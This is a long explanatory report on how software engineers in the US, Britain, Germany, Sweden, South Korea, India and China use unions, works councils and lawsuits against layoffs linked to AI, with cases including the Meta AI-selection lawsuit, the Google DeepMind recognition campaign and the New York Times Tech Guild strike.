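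Suppose 500 of the imaginary company's 900 engineers sign up for the union, the company unlawfully threatens them, and the union loses the election. Under Cemex, the NLRB could order the company to negotiate anyway. Under Gissel, the NLRB's lawyers would also have to show that a second election could not be fair.

Two appeals courts considered the change in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Cemex Under Pressure* (2026). In March, the Sixth Circuit rejected it in a case about a Kentucky distillery. Before the union vote, managers had given workers a raise of $4 an hour, a more flexible holiday policy and bottles of bourbon. The union lost 45 to 14. The court agreed that the employer had broken the law, but ruled that the NLRB had adopted Cemex improperly by using a single case to create a general rule.

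In April, the Ninth Circuit upheld the bargaining order against Cemex, a building materials company that had threatened job losses and fired a prominent union supporter. The court relied only on the Gissel standard and did not decide whether the 2023 rule was valid. The Supreme Court declined in October to hear the company's appeal, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*. That left the order in place and the rule's validity undecided.

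The law firm Proskauer noted after the Sixth Circuit's ruling that the NLRB would keep applying Cemex until the board or the Supreme Court reversed it. The board's Republican members now have enough votes to reverse it. Engineers planning a campaign would be unwise to rely on Cemex, because the rule could be reversed before their case reaches the board.

### What the Meta lawsuit shows about individual claims

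Most engineers have no union to challenge a layoff for them, so they must rely on individual legal rights. Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in federal court in California on 13 July 2026. Meta had selected all of them for that year's layoffs, and each had taken protected leave and requested or received an accommodation for a disability, according to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026).

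The plaintiffs allege that Meta used AI tools to score and rank its staff. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the data allegedly included keystrokes, browser history, messages and how much each person used AI. Someone on maternity leave produces little of this data, and the plaintiffs say Meta did not adjust for that, so lawful absence looked like poor performance. They brought 21 legal claims, including disability and sex discrimination.

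Meta denies the allegations. One of its human resources directors stated that business leaders made the selections, using criteria such as past performance ratings, length of service and skills, and that AI made none of the decisions. That does not fully answer the plaintiffs' argument, because a manager can make the final choice while relying on ratings that AI tools helped to produce. The plaintiffs have yet to prove that this happened. Judge William Orrick said of them that "they were not in the rooms where it happened" (Reuters, *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, 2026).

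Meta's employment agreements were another obstacle because they required the workers to settle disputes through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Each worker has to bring a separate, confidential claim. In Epic Systems v. Lewis (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that employers may require individual arbitration even though Section 7 protects group action. Christine Webber, a civil rights lawyer, told Reuters that a worker who proved in arbitration that a system discriminated could not share the evidence with colleagues.

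The workers therefore asked the court only to keep them in their jobs until the arbitrators decided. Their agreements contained a narrow exception for urgent court orders, but companies usually use such exceptions in disputes over matters like stolen trade secrets, according to a version of the Reuters analysis published by the stock exchange operator Euronext.

On 17 July, Judge Orrick refused to issue an emergency order. He found that the workers had raised serious questions, but that money could later make up for most of their losses, including wages, health insurance and shares. "Loss of immigration is different," he wrote, as quoted in Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. Four of the plaintiffs had visas that Meta sponsored. Chowdhury (2026) reported in *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US* that the judge gave the company until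 23 July to explain "how and why" it had selected them.

That explanation was the workers' main success in court. At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said they were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order because the evidence so far did not show that their claims would probably succeed. Miller (2026) reported in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the judge thought arbitration was a better place for the claims, including the request for an independent audit of Meta's selections.

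The workers may still win compensation or their jobs back. But their claims concern how Meta chose whom to lay off, and a victory would not establish that it had to negotiate over cutting 8,000 jobs. A recognised union could have asked for the selection criteria during effects bargaining, and Meta would have had to provide information relevant to those talks. The union could then have proposed excluding periods of leave from the ratings before anyone lost a job.

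## Union recognition in Britain and the Google DeepMind campaign

British employers must consult staff before large redundancies, whether or not there is a union. A union can ask a tribunal to make an unwilling employer recognise it, but only for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Researchers at Google DeepMind in London are using this procedure, though their main complaint is about military contracts, not layoffs.

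### How statutory recognition works

An employer can voluntarily recognise a union to bargain over whatever subjects the two sides choose. If it refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal. The CAC's guide *Statutory Recognition* describes the procedure for applications received from 30 October 2026. The procedure applies in England, Scotland and Wales to employers with at least 21 workers.

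The union first sends the employer a written request identifying the bargaining unit it wants. The employer has 10 working days to respond. If it refuses outright or ignores the request, the union can go to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). If it offers to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days, or longer if they agree, and can ask the state-funded conciliation service Acas to help.

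Once the union applies, the employer has five working days to reply and give the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) a list of everyone in the proposed unit. A panel of three, including one member with experience representing employers and one with experience representing workers, then decides whether to accept the application. The CAC's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) in a case about security and reception staff came 29 days after their union applied.

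If the two sides disagree about the bargaining unit, the panel decides it next. Wikimedia's British staff, whom a company called Safeguard legally employs on the foundation's behalf, have reached this stage because the two sides could not agree on how to treat managers. According to Wiki Workers United, the CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November.

The panel can declare the union recognised without a vote if more than half of the unit are already members. Otherwise it can hold a ballot, which the union wins with a majority of the votes cast. If the union loses, the CAC cannot accept another application from it for much the same unit within three years of accepting the first.

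If the union wins recognition but cannot agree with the employer on how to negotiate, the CAC sets a legally enforceable procedure, and the employer must also consult the union about training. The employer must follow the procedure but does not have to accept the union's demands, and it can refuse to discuss which AI tools it buys or how many engineers it needs. US law is broader because it also covers other working conditions, such as the hidden cameras in the Colgate-Palmolive case.

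### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 has changed

The table shows the changes already in force that matter most to engineers.

| Subject | Old rule | New rule | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support needed to apply for recognition | 10% of the unit are members, and a majority would probably favour recognition | Membership test only, which ministers can set between 2% and 10% | April 2026 |
| Support needed to win a ballot | A majority of votes, from at least 40% of the unit | A majority of votes | April 2026 |
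| Entering a workplace to recruit | No general right | Unions can seek an access agreement, and the CAC can impose one | 30 October 2026 |
| Penalty for not consulting on large redundancies | Up to 90 days' pay per employee | Up to 180 days' pay per employee | April 2026 |

Under the old test for applications, unions had to find majority support for recognition before the CAC would consider a ballot. They did this with petitions such as Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which employees could sign without having joined a union. Unite promised to share their names only with the CAC or Acas, not with Google.

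Union access to workplaces could matter more at software companies, where few people have met a union official. An employer that keeps refusing access can be fined up to £500,000 (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change*). Access lets a union talk to staff but does not oblige the employer to bargain with it.

### What employers must do before large redundancies

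An employer that plans to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult their representatives. Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, or 45 days if the employer plans 100 or more. The employer must also notify the government, and tell the representatives in writing why it wants to cut the jobs, how many will go and how it will choose whom to dismiss. It must consult "with a view to reaching agreement" on ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number or soften their effects, but can go ahead if the talks fail.

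An employer that recognises a union for the affected staff must consult that union. Otherwise it consults representatives the employees elect. Recognition for pay, hours and holidays therefore also gives a union a formal role in redundancies, although the union cannot require the employer to bargain over them.

If a company replaced 200 engineers at its London office with AI agents without consulting anyone, an engineer on £96,000 a year could receive an award of up to about £47,000. The total for all 200 could exceed £9 million, which is enough to affect how a company plans a layoff. In the US, the usual minimum for failing to bargain over a layoff's effects is only two weeks' pay.

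The duty has a gap similar to the one in the US notice law. A company that cuts 15 jobs at each of five offices may not have to consult anyone collectively, because no establishment reaches 20. Parliament has approved a further threshold that will count redundancies across the whole business, and the government plans to introduce it in 2027.

### The campaign at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models. Its employees began organising after February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal.

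In early May, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed a request for recognition. The CWU, whose branch for technology workers is United Tech and Allied Workers, made the request jointly with Unite, a large general union. Several headlines reported that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise, but Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, explained that the wider workforce had not voted. Google said the same: "At this stage in the process, there has been no vote to unionize." The result shows that union members were united, but it is little evidence of what their colleagues think. The CWU has spoken of "unprecedented numbers" joining without saying how many.

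The organisers wanted Google to stop the US military and Israel from using its AI, restore the abandoned pledge and create an independent ethics body, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They also wanted individuals to be able to refuse projects on moral grounds. AI Directory, summarising a report in The Verge, adds that they asked in their letter for a say in how Google uses AI when it affects their jobs.

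On 19 May, Google declined the unions' request for voluntary recognition but offered to meet them through Acas, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The offer delayed any application to the CAC, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) noted. The Communication Workers Union nevertheless welcomed the talks and said in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) that it expected them to lead to a formal ballot.

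The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". On 12 November, almost six months after Google's refusal, the two unions applied to the CAC. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, includes a reply from company spokesperson Tom Hewett, who said the company respected employees' right to decide for themselves, had listened to supporters and opponents of the union, and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

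In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had helped with the union campaign, had resigned over DeepMind's existing military contracts. Her public resignation put more pressure on the company. She also published an employment contract that barred staff from disparaging DeepMind for life. The company is now considering changing that clause, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

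On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that staff would vote soon, but gave no date. The Central Arbitration Committee must accept the application, and the bargaining unit must be defined, before any ballot can take place.

Reports put the size of that unit at either 1,000 or 1,200 people. Bot Mutiny gives about 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn writes that the office has 1,200 people and assumes that the union would represent all of them. Most likely, 1,200 is everyone at the London office and 1,000 is the narrower group in the application. The CWU's figure, "over 1,000", is consistent with either number.

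The organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 will vote. If 601 people voted, 301 votes, about a quarter of the office, would be enough to win. Under the old 40% rule, the union would have needed 480.

Even a clear win might not give the organisers what they want most. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind argues staff could bargain only over subjects such as pay and hours, not over which contracts they work on. This is largely right if the CAC imposes recognition. A union could still raise military work in meetings, and Google could agree to discuss it, but the CAC could not force Google to. The same limit would apply to most demands about automation.

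### What DeepMind implies about layoffs

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, and its human resources staff worry more about researchers leaving. Its employees have still taken a union campaign further than most engineers at large technology companies have. AI researchers can therefore mount a serious campaign without layoffs at their own employer, and this case does not fit the claim that such layoffs are the main cause of unionisation.

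Job security may even have helped, because retaliation is less of a threat to people who can easily find other work. Researchers who are hard to replace may also expect managers to treat them more carefully.

Layoffs elsewhere still seem to have had some influence on the campaign. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. In 2018 a petition and several resignations had been enough to make Google abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. One DeepMind researcher described a union as a way of "restoring that leverage". On this account, layoffs made informal protest less effective, so people who had relied on it turned to a union even though their own jobs were fairly safe.

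Fear of automation was a smaller motive. Some employees told Steinhorn that they should unionise now, before companies claim that AI can replace researchers too. Steinhorn spoke only to Liguori and two anonymous union supporters, so the interviews don't show how common this worry is. But the reasoning is sensible, because recognition is easier to win while the employer still needs the workers seeking it.

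Layoffs were a more direct cause of an earlier campaign at Google's British offices. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* listed the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about performance reviews and pay as reasons to organise. The two unions took a claim to the Central Arbitration Committee, which published its record of the case in *CAC Outcome* (2025). Google said in May 2026 that it still recognised no union at Google UK. The campaign was open to staff throughout the country, who are harder to organise than colleagues in one laboratory. Its slower progress therefore does not show that military contracts motivate people more than layoffs do.

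### Meta's London staff

Layoffs and surveillance together set off a union drive at Meta's London office in spring 2026. An employee there told Tech Policy Press that colleagues had accepted the risk of losing their jobs as a fair exchange for high pay. The employee said they changed their minds when Meta also began recording their computer use and moved thousands of people into AI teams, where some described the work as labelling data.

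The employee changed their name on internal systems to "Union Rep", approached several unions and chose United Tech and Allied Workers. A few weeks later they reported a "good number" of sign-ups and hoped to reach thousands. Meta did not respond to Tech Policy Press's request for comment.

According to the employee, the union needed only 500 people to sign up to win recognition. That is 10% of Meta's roughly 5,000 staff in Britain, which would meet the traditional membership test for an application covering all of them. To be recognised, the union would still have to win a ballot or sign up more than half of those staff.

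This is better evidence than the DeepMind campaign that layoffs contribute to organising, although it comes mainly from one organiser. It also suggests that layoffs alone were not enough, since staff who had put up with earlier cuts objected when the company began using their daily work to train AI.

### Prospect's access agreements with Meta and Google

Meta then let a different union, Prospect, speak to its staff under an access agreement signed in September. Prospect has more than 160,000 members and already had some at Meta. The agreement covers all 5,000 British employees, according to Telecompaper's *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union*. Collins (2026) reported in *Meta gives Prospect Union access to UK employees ahead of new deadline* that Meta will also tell them about their right to join a union.

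Google made a similar agreement with Prospect, announced on 2 November, three days after the new right of access took effect. Prospect can now contact staff online and hold recruitment sessions at offices including King's Cross in London. Google has more than 7,000 employees in Britain. A Google spokesperson said the company had signed "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" and wanted to preserve "respectful, direct dialogue" with staff (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

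The timing and Google's explanation suggest that this agreement resulted more from the law than from layoffs or pressure from employees. Stan reports that Prospect wants to recruit enough members to seek recognition, and wants a say over pay, flexible working and the introduction of AI. Prospect has not yet achieved any of these aims.

Prospect's arrival could also make recognition harder for the other unions. The CAC generally cannot accept an application covering workers for whom the employer already recognises another independent union, so a company could try to block a determined union by recognising one it prefers. There is no sign that Google plans to do this. It has granted Prospect access but not recognition, so the DeepMind application can still proceed.

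## Works councils, sector agreements and company unions in Europe and Asia

Google's British employees must recruit union members and win recognition before the company has to bargain with them. The German software company SAP must negotiate with elected staff representatives before a mass layoff, whether or not any employees belong to a union. Representation and bargaining rights differ again in Sweden, South Korea, India and China, so similar job cuts have led to strike threats in one country and individual lawsuits in another.

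### Germany: the works council at SAP

A works council is an elected body that represents the employees of a workplace, separately from any union. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, any workplace with at least five permanent employees can have one, but the staff have to start the process. Three employees, or a union with a member there, can call a meeting to choose an election committee. If those at the meeting refuse, a labour court can appoint the committee. Employees then elect the council by secret ballot for four years, and the employer pays its costs. A council for a workplace of 1,000 employees has 13 members.

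The organisers of a works council do not need majority support, as they would in a US union campaign, and this is how SAP came to have one. The company had no works council for more than 30 years after its founding in 1972. In March 2006, about 91% of those voting at a staff meeting opposed having one. Three employees who belonged to IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, went to the labour court anyway. SAP's management gave up its resistance, and the staff elected a council that June.

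In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before it introduces or uses a technical system "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A coding assistant that records how many of its suggestions each engineer accepts would probably be covered. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints half of its members, and a neutral chair has the deciding vote. Meta would have needed the council's agreement or a committee decision before recording keystrokes at a German office with a works council.

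But this right does not cover every use of AI. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg allowed a company to let its staff use ChatGPT without the works council's consent. The staff used it in a browser with their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they did. A council also cannot block a tool on the grounds that it might make engineers redundant.

A company with more than 20 employees must tell the council about a planned mass layoff in good time and negotiate two agreements. The first, a reconciliation of interests, covers whether, when and how the cuts take place. The second, a social plan, compensates employees with severance pay, retraining or early retirement. The council cannot force the employer to sign a reconciliation of interests, but if talks on the social plan fail, the conciliation committee can impose one.

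In a workplace of 1,000 engineers, the council can insist on a social plan if the employer dismisses at least 100 of them. Negotiators often start from half a month's pay for each year of service. An engineer earning €8,000 a month after 12 years would then get €48,000, though a profitable company may have to pay much more.

Dismissing people individually is also difficult. The employer has to show that the job no longer exists and that it has no other suitable vacancy. It must then choose among comparable employees by length of service, age, dependants and disability, which tends to protect older staff. Companies therefore often pay people to leave voluntarily. SAP did this in Germany during its 2024 restructuring, which it first expected to affect about 8,000 jobs worldwide and later up to 10,000.

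On 26 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that SAP was preparing another round of job cuts, affecting at least 10,000 jobs, or at least 9% of its worldwide staff. Netzwoche's *SAP erwägt den Abbau von mehr als 10'000 Stellen* (2026) describes the aim as advancing an "AI-first" strategy. *SAP erwägt Abbau von mindestens 10.000 Stellen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the cuts would focus on product development and sales, and that some departments might lose up to 20% of their staff. SAP has not made a final decision, and the number could still change in negotiations with employee representatives. One representative expects an announcement in late January 2027.

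These negotiations could improve the terms for German staff and perhaps save some of their jobs. But they cover only Germany, and SAP could respond by cutting more jobs elsewhere. The council cannot call a strike or negotiate general pay rises. Those are matters for a union, and SAP has no collective agreement with one. An engineer at SAP's headquarters in Walldorf can benefit from a social plan without joining a union, so fear of layoffs may do less to increase union membership there than in California.

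### Sweden: Klarna and Spotify

Unions and employers' organisations in Sweden set pay through collective agreements, and there is no statutory minimum wage, as the Swedish National Mediation Office explains. Roughly nine in ten employees are covered by such an agreement. Unions do not have to win a recognition vote. No law obliges an employer to sign an agreement, but a union can call a strike against one that refuses, and other unions can legally strike in sympathy.

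By default, Swedish law protects the longest-serving employees among those doing similar work from layoffs, although an employer may exempt three employees it especially wants to keep. Under a collective agreement, the union and the employer can negotiate a different order of layoffs. Agreements for office staff usually also pay for career advice and extra income support after a layoff.

The payments company Klarna had no collective agreement and little history of union activity when it cut about 10% of its staff in 2022. Unions then spent nearly a year trying to negotiate an agreement. On 26 October 2023, Unionen, a large union for office workers, and Engineers of Sweden (Sveriges Ingenjörer) gave notice of a strike. Three more unions announced solidarity action, according to DIK, one of the three. Sveriges Ingenjörer's *Klarna signs a collective bargaining agreement with Engineers of Sweden*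 reports that talks resumed with the help of state mediators. Klarna agreed to sign on 3 November, before anyone had stopped work.

The unions never had to prove how many Klarna employees supported them. The Local reported that Unionen and Engineers of Sweden would not discuss their membership in detail because they feared the company would pressure staff.

The agreement did not stop Klarna from shrinking. The company had about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 and about 3,400 two years later. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, credited AI for much of the reduction and said in 2024 that the company had largely stopped hiring. Klarna claimed that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, after Siemiatkowski admitted that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of the service.

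Most of the reduction came from not replacing people who left. Siemiatkowski said 15% to 20% of staff left each year. At 18%, a company with 5,000 employees would shrink to about 3,360 in two years without layoffs. Rules on notice, selection and severance apply only when an employer dismisses someone, so the agreement gave the unions few ways to oppose this method.

Union representatives hoped that the Klarna deal would "spark" a similar one at Spotify, according to Tech.eu's *Klarna employees “relieved” after strike averted* (2023). Spotify had already ended talks with unions that year without signing, saying its existing terms were good enough. In December 2023 it announced cuts of 17% of its staff worldwide, about 1,500 people. It still had to negotiate over redundancies in Sweden, where an employer with no collective agreement must consult every union that has members among the affected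 staff. Spotify set the severance itself, at an average of about five months' pay.

The Spotify unions did not call a strike. Strikes can fail even in Sweden. Mechanics at Tesla walked out the day after the Klarna notice and still had no agreement two years later, despite sympathy action by dockers, electricians and postal workers. Klarna was probably easier to persuade because it was preparing to go public and had more to lose from a long dispute.

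### South Korea: unions at Naver, Kakao and Nexon

South Korea's constitution protects the rights to organise, bargain and strike. A union does not need majority support to demand negotiations, though unions at the same employer normally have to bargain together.

In 2018, workers formed unions at three of South Korea's main internet and games companies: the search company Naver in April, the games company Nexon in September, and Kakao, which runs the messaging service KakaoTalk, in October. Long hours were a more important cause than layoffs. Many contracts included a fixed sum for overtime, regardless of the hours worked, and Nexon's union got the company to end this system in 2019. All three unions are branches of a national union for chemical, textile and food workers, which gave them experienced negotiators from the start.

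The recent disputes have mostly been about sharing profits. In June 2025 staff at Neople, a studio owned by Nexon, held what was reportedly the first strike in the Korean games industry. They wanted 4% of the studio's operating profit as bonuses.

Kakao's dispute in 2026 was about both pay and job security. The union wanted bonuses equal to 13% or 14% of operating profit. It also called for an end to sales, spin-offs and restructuring that it blamed on poor management, according to Digital Today. On 10 June about 1,500 members stopped work for four hours, the first strike in the company's 20-year history. Members struck again on 29 June by taking leave and logging off for the day. The union counted 2,100 participants out of 5,000 members, while Kakao counted 800. *Kakao union stages 1-day walkout after partial strike* (Nam, 2026) reported no major disruption to KakaoTalk, because non-union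 employees and emergency staff could keep it running.

Members of Kakao's union approved a settlement on 7 August. It included a 6.3% increase in the salary budget and a bonus of 3 million won, about $2,000, as 정 (2026) reported in *카카오 노사, 3개월 만에 임금 협상 타결*. The main terms Kakao announced contained no promise to stop selling businesses or cutting jobs, and talks continued at two of its affiliates, including the games studio XLGAMES.

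The "Yellow Envelope" amendments to the Trade Union Act, which took effect on 10 March 2026, have made it easier for Korean unions to raise job cuts in negotiations. Courts and the labour ministry had previously treated layoffs as a decision for management alone. Sohn and Flemer, in *Beginning March 2026*, explain that unions can now bargain over layoffs and transfers that substantially affect working conditions. They cannot bargain over a decision to close or sell part of a business, but they can bargain over any layoffs that follow from it.

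The labour ministry applied the same distinction to AI in a guideline of 3 September 2026. According to the lawyer 김 (2026), in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나*, an employer must negotiate once a change in working conditions can objectively be expected, for example because it has announced a redundancy plan or is known to be drawing one up. It does not have to negotiate over the decision to adopt AI, or merely because AI might one day lead to job cuts.

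Suppose a Korean company buys coding agents in January and starts planning in June to dismiss 200 engineers. The union could not insist on talks about the purchase, but it could demand talks about the dismissals once it had confirmed that the plan existed. By June, though, the company might already have reorganised its work around the agents. The law on when a union can demand talks is still clearer in Korea than in the United States.

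The guideline also weakens the unions' main pay demand. 이 (2026) reported in *정부 “영업이익 N% 성과급, 파업 대상 아니다”* that, in the ministry's view, employers need not negotiate over bonuses set as a fixed share of operating profit, and unions may not strike for them. This seems to rule out the bonus formulas that staff at Neople and Kakao had demanded. The guideline is only the ministry's view, though, and courts may interpret the law differently.

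Naver's union is testing another part of the law, which extends the duty to bargain to companies that have real control over the working conditions of another firm's staff. The union wants Naver to negotiate jointly for 15 affiliates, saying their own managers lack the authority to make important decisions. The union's president, Oh Se-yoon, said separate talks at each company add up to 150 meetings a year (정, 2026, *네이버 노조, 사측에 '통합교섭' 요구*). Critics say joint talks would take longer because pay and conditions differ between the companies.

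Naver denies having that kind of control over its affiliates' staff. A regional labour commission rejected the union's claim in October (이데일리, 2026, *네이버 노조 통합교섭 제동*), and on 4 December the union asked the national commission to review the decision (유, 2026, *네이버 노조, 통합교섭 시정신청 기각 불복*). The outcome matters for layoffs because a parent company can decide to shrink or sell an affiliate whose union is bargaining with people who have no power to stop it.

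### India: the cuts at Tata Consultancy Services

In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, said it would cut about 2% of its workforce, roughly 12,000 people, mostly in middle and senior positions. Many observers blamed AI, but the chief executive, K. Krithivasan, said the company could not find suitable work for people with their skills. The workforce fell by almost 20,000 between July and September, though this includes people who left by choice.

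TCS had no recognised union. The Karnataka State IT/ITeS Employees Union (KITU), founded in 2017, complained to the state's labour department and organised protests. The Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES), a group based in Pune, asked the national government to intervene and accused TCS of forcing people to resign. Employees who resign generally give up the legal protections that come with dismissal. TCS said the unions had greatly exaggerated the number of cuts.

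Those protections depend on whether an engineer counts as a "workman". The Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 used this term for people doing manual, technical, clerical and similar work. It excluded managers and supervisors who earned more than 10,000 rupees a month. The Industrial Relations Code, which replaced the Act in November 2025, uses "worker" instead and raises the limit for supervisors to 18,000 rupees, about $200. Almost any engineer who mainly supervises others earns more than that.

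An engineer who mainly writes code probably qualifies as a worker, however high the salary. A team leader's status depends on their actual duties. In 2022, seven years after TCS dismissed an engineer, a labour court in Chennai ordered the company to reinstate him with back pay, rejecting its argument that he was not a workman. The 2025 cuts fell mainly on middle and senior staff, who are the most likely to face the same argument.

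Workers with at least a year's service are entitled to a month's notice, or pay in its place, and 15 days' pay for each year of service. After ten years this comes to about five months' salary. Large factories, mines and plantations also need government permission to cut jobs, but software companies do not. TCS reportedly offered between six months' and two years' pay to some of the people it dismissed, which is more than the law requires for many of them. The publicity may have encouraged the company to be generous, but it had other reasons too, including its reputation as a stable employer.

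KITU and NITES drew the attention of labour officials, but no ruling stopped the cuts. Both would also find it hard to gain the right to bargain, because few Indian software workers belong to any union. The new code makes a union the sole negotiator only if at least 51% of the workers at an establishment support it. If no union reaches that level, those with at least 20% support each can sit on a joint negotiating council.

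### China: lawsuits instead of unions

Chinese workers cannot legally form independent unions. Every union must belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party controls, and a new branch needs approval from the level above it. Company branches tend to arrange welfare and social activities and rarely oppose management.

Chinese programmers protested online in March 2019, when an anonymous user created a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The name was a joke about working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week and ending up in intensive care. Contributors listed companies with such hours and wrote a software licence that barred anyone who broke labour laws from using their code. More than 200,000 users marked the page as a favourite within a few weeks. Several Chinese browsers blocked the page, but China's censors could not easily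 block GitHub itself because technology companies relied on it.

China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry declared the 996 schedule illegal in August 2021. The protest two years earlier had helped make the issue prominent, but by then the government was restricting technology companies for several other reasons. The protesters never formed a lasting organisation or negotiated with an employer.

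Workers who lose their jobs to AI have had more success through arbitration and the courts. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a worker surnamed Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When AI took over the job, the company offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract.

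China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss someone if a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled that adopting AI, unlike a merger or relocation, was not such a change, and that an offer with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. The dismissal was therefore unlawful, and the company had to pay more than 260,000 yuan, according to *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026).

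An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar conclusion about a map data collector in a case published in December 2025. It reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not make its employee bear the consequences. NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) mentions several more such disputes in other cities.

These decisions make it more expensive to replace workers with AI. Lawful severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes twice as much. For an engineer who earns 25,000 yuan a month and has ten years of service, the difference is 250,000 yuan. Workers can also ask for their jobs back, although many prefer the money.

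But the rulings do not forbid AI layoffs. Chinese authorities publish such cases as guidance, and the cases do not bind other courts as precedents do in the United States. A company could also offer a better alternative job than the one Zhou refused. Large layoffs fall under a different article of the same law, which lists "major technological innovation" as a possible ground for cutting 20 or more jobs. The employer must first try to change people's contracts, consult the staff or the official union, and report its plan to the labour authorities. A company that replaces 200 engineers may therefore have a stronger legal defence than one that replaces a single worker.

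### Representation before and after the cuts

The table compares the cases in which workers lost their jobs or tried to protect them.

| Case | Representation beforehand | Effect on job losses | Effect on terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP, 2024 | Works council since 2006 | Voluntary exits in Germany, but the global total rose | Severance and early retirement |
| Klarna, 2023–2024 | Agreement signed after the 2022 layoffs | No clear effect | Little, as most people left by choice |
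| Spotify, 2023 | Union members but no agreement | No clear effect | Company set the severance |
| Kakao, 2026 | Union since 2018 | No job guarantee announced | Pay rise and bonus for current staff |
| TCS, 2025 | No recognised union | No clear effect | Some large packages, for uncertain reasons |
| Zhou in Hangzhou | No independent union | Job lost | More compensation |

Klarna is the only one of these cases in which layoffs came shortly before a successful demand for a collective agreement, and even there the unions that made the demand were already large and well funded. SAP's works council and Kakao's union both predated the recent cuts by years. In India, the layoffs drew attention to two existing groups, but neither gained the right to negotiate.

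The evidence that representation improves the terms on which workers leave is stronger than the evidence that it saves jobs. SAP's German staff could leave with a package instead of facing compulsory dismissal, but the company still reduced its workforce. Expensive social plans may also deter some layoffs before they are announced, though that effect would not be visible in these cases. But Zhou won compensation without a union, and Spotify paid severance without signing an agreement, so good packages do not always result from collective bargaining.

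## What a union can win against layoffs, and how much pressure engineers can apply

A union with the right to bargain still needs a way to pressure the employer into an agreement. Boeing's engineers had one in 2000, because the company could not deliver aircraft without their signatures. Software often keeps running when its engineers stop work, so it is less clear what most of them could achieve by striking. The best American test of this so far was a strike at a newspaper.

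### The strike at the New York Times

The New York Times Tech Guild represents more than 700 engineers, analysts, designers, and product and programme managers who build the paper's websites and apps. It is part of the NewsGuild of New York, which also represents the paper's journalists. The first conversation about a union took place in November 2018, well before the technology layoffs, according to a timeline in the guild's *Let's build the future of journalism together*. Staff announced the union in April 2021, management refused to recognise it, and 83% of voters backed it in a March 2022 election.

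Talks on a first contract began that July. More than two years later the two sides still had no agreement, and 95% of voters authorised a strike. Bargaining then went from one or two sessions a month to several in a week, a union leader told The Objective (2024), a publication about journalism. Members wanted fairer pay, guarantees on remote work and a "just cause" rule, under which the company would need a good reason to dismiss anyone. They also wanted limits on subcontracting, according to CWA District 2-13's *New York Times Tech Guild Goes Out on ULP Strike*.

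Tech workers at the New York Times walked out on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, and stayed out for eight days. Fortune (2024) reported that the strikers asked readers not to play Wordle or use the paper's cooking app. The Objective called this the longest and largest strike of tech workers in American history, but that is true only if tech workers exclude Boeing's engineers, who had held a longer and larger strike.

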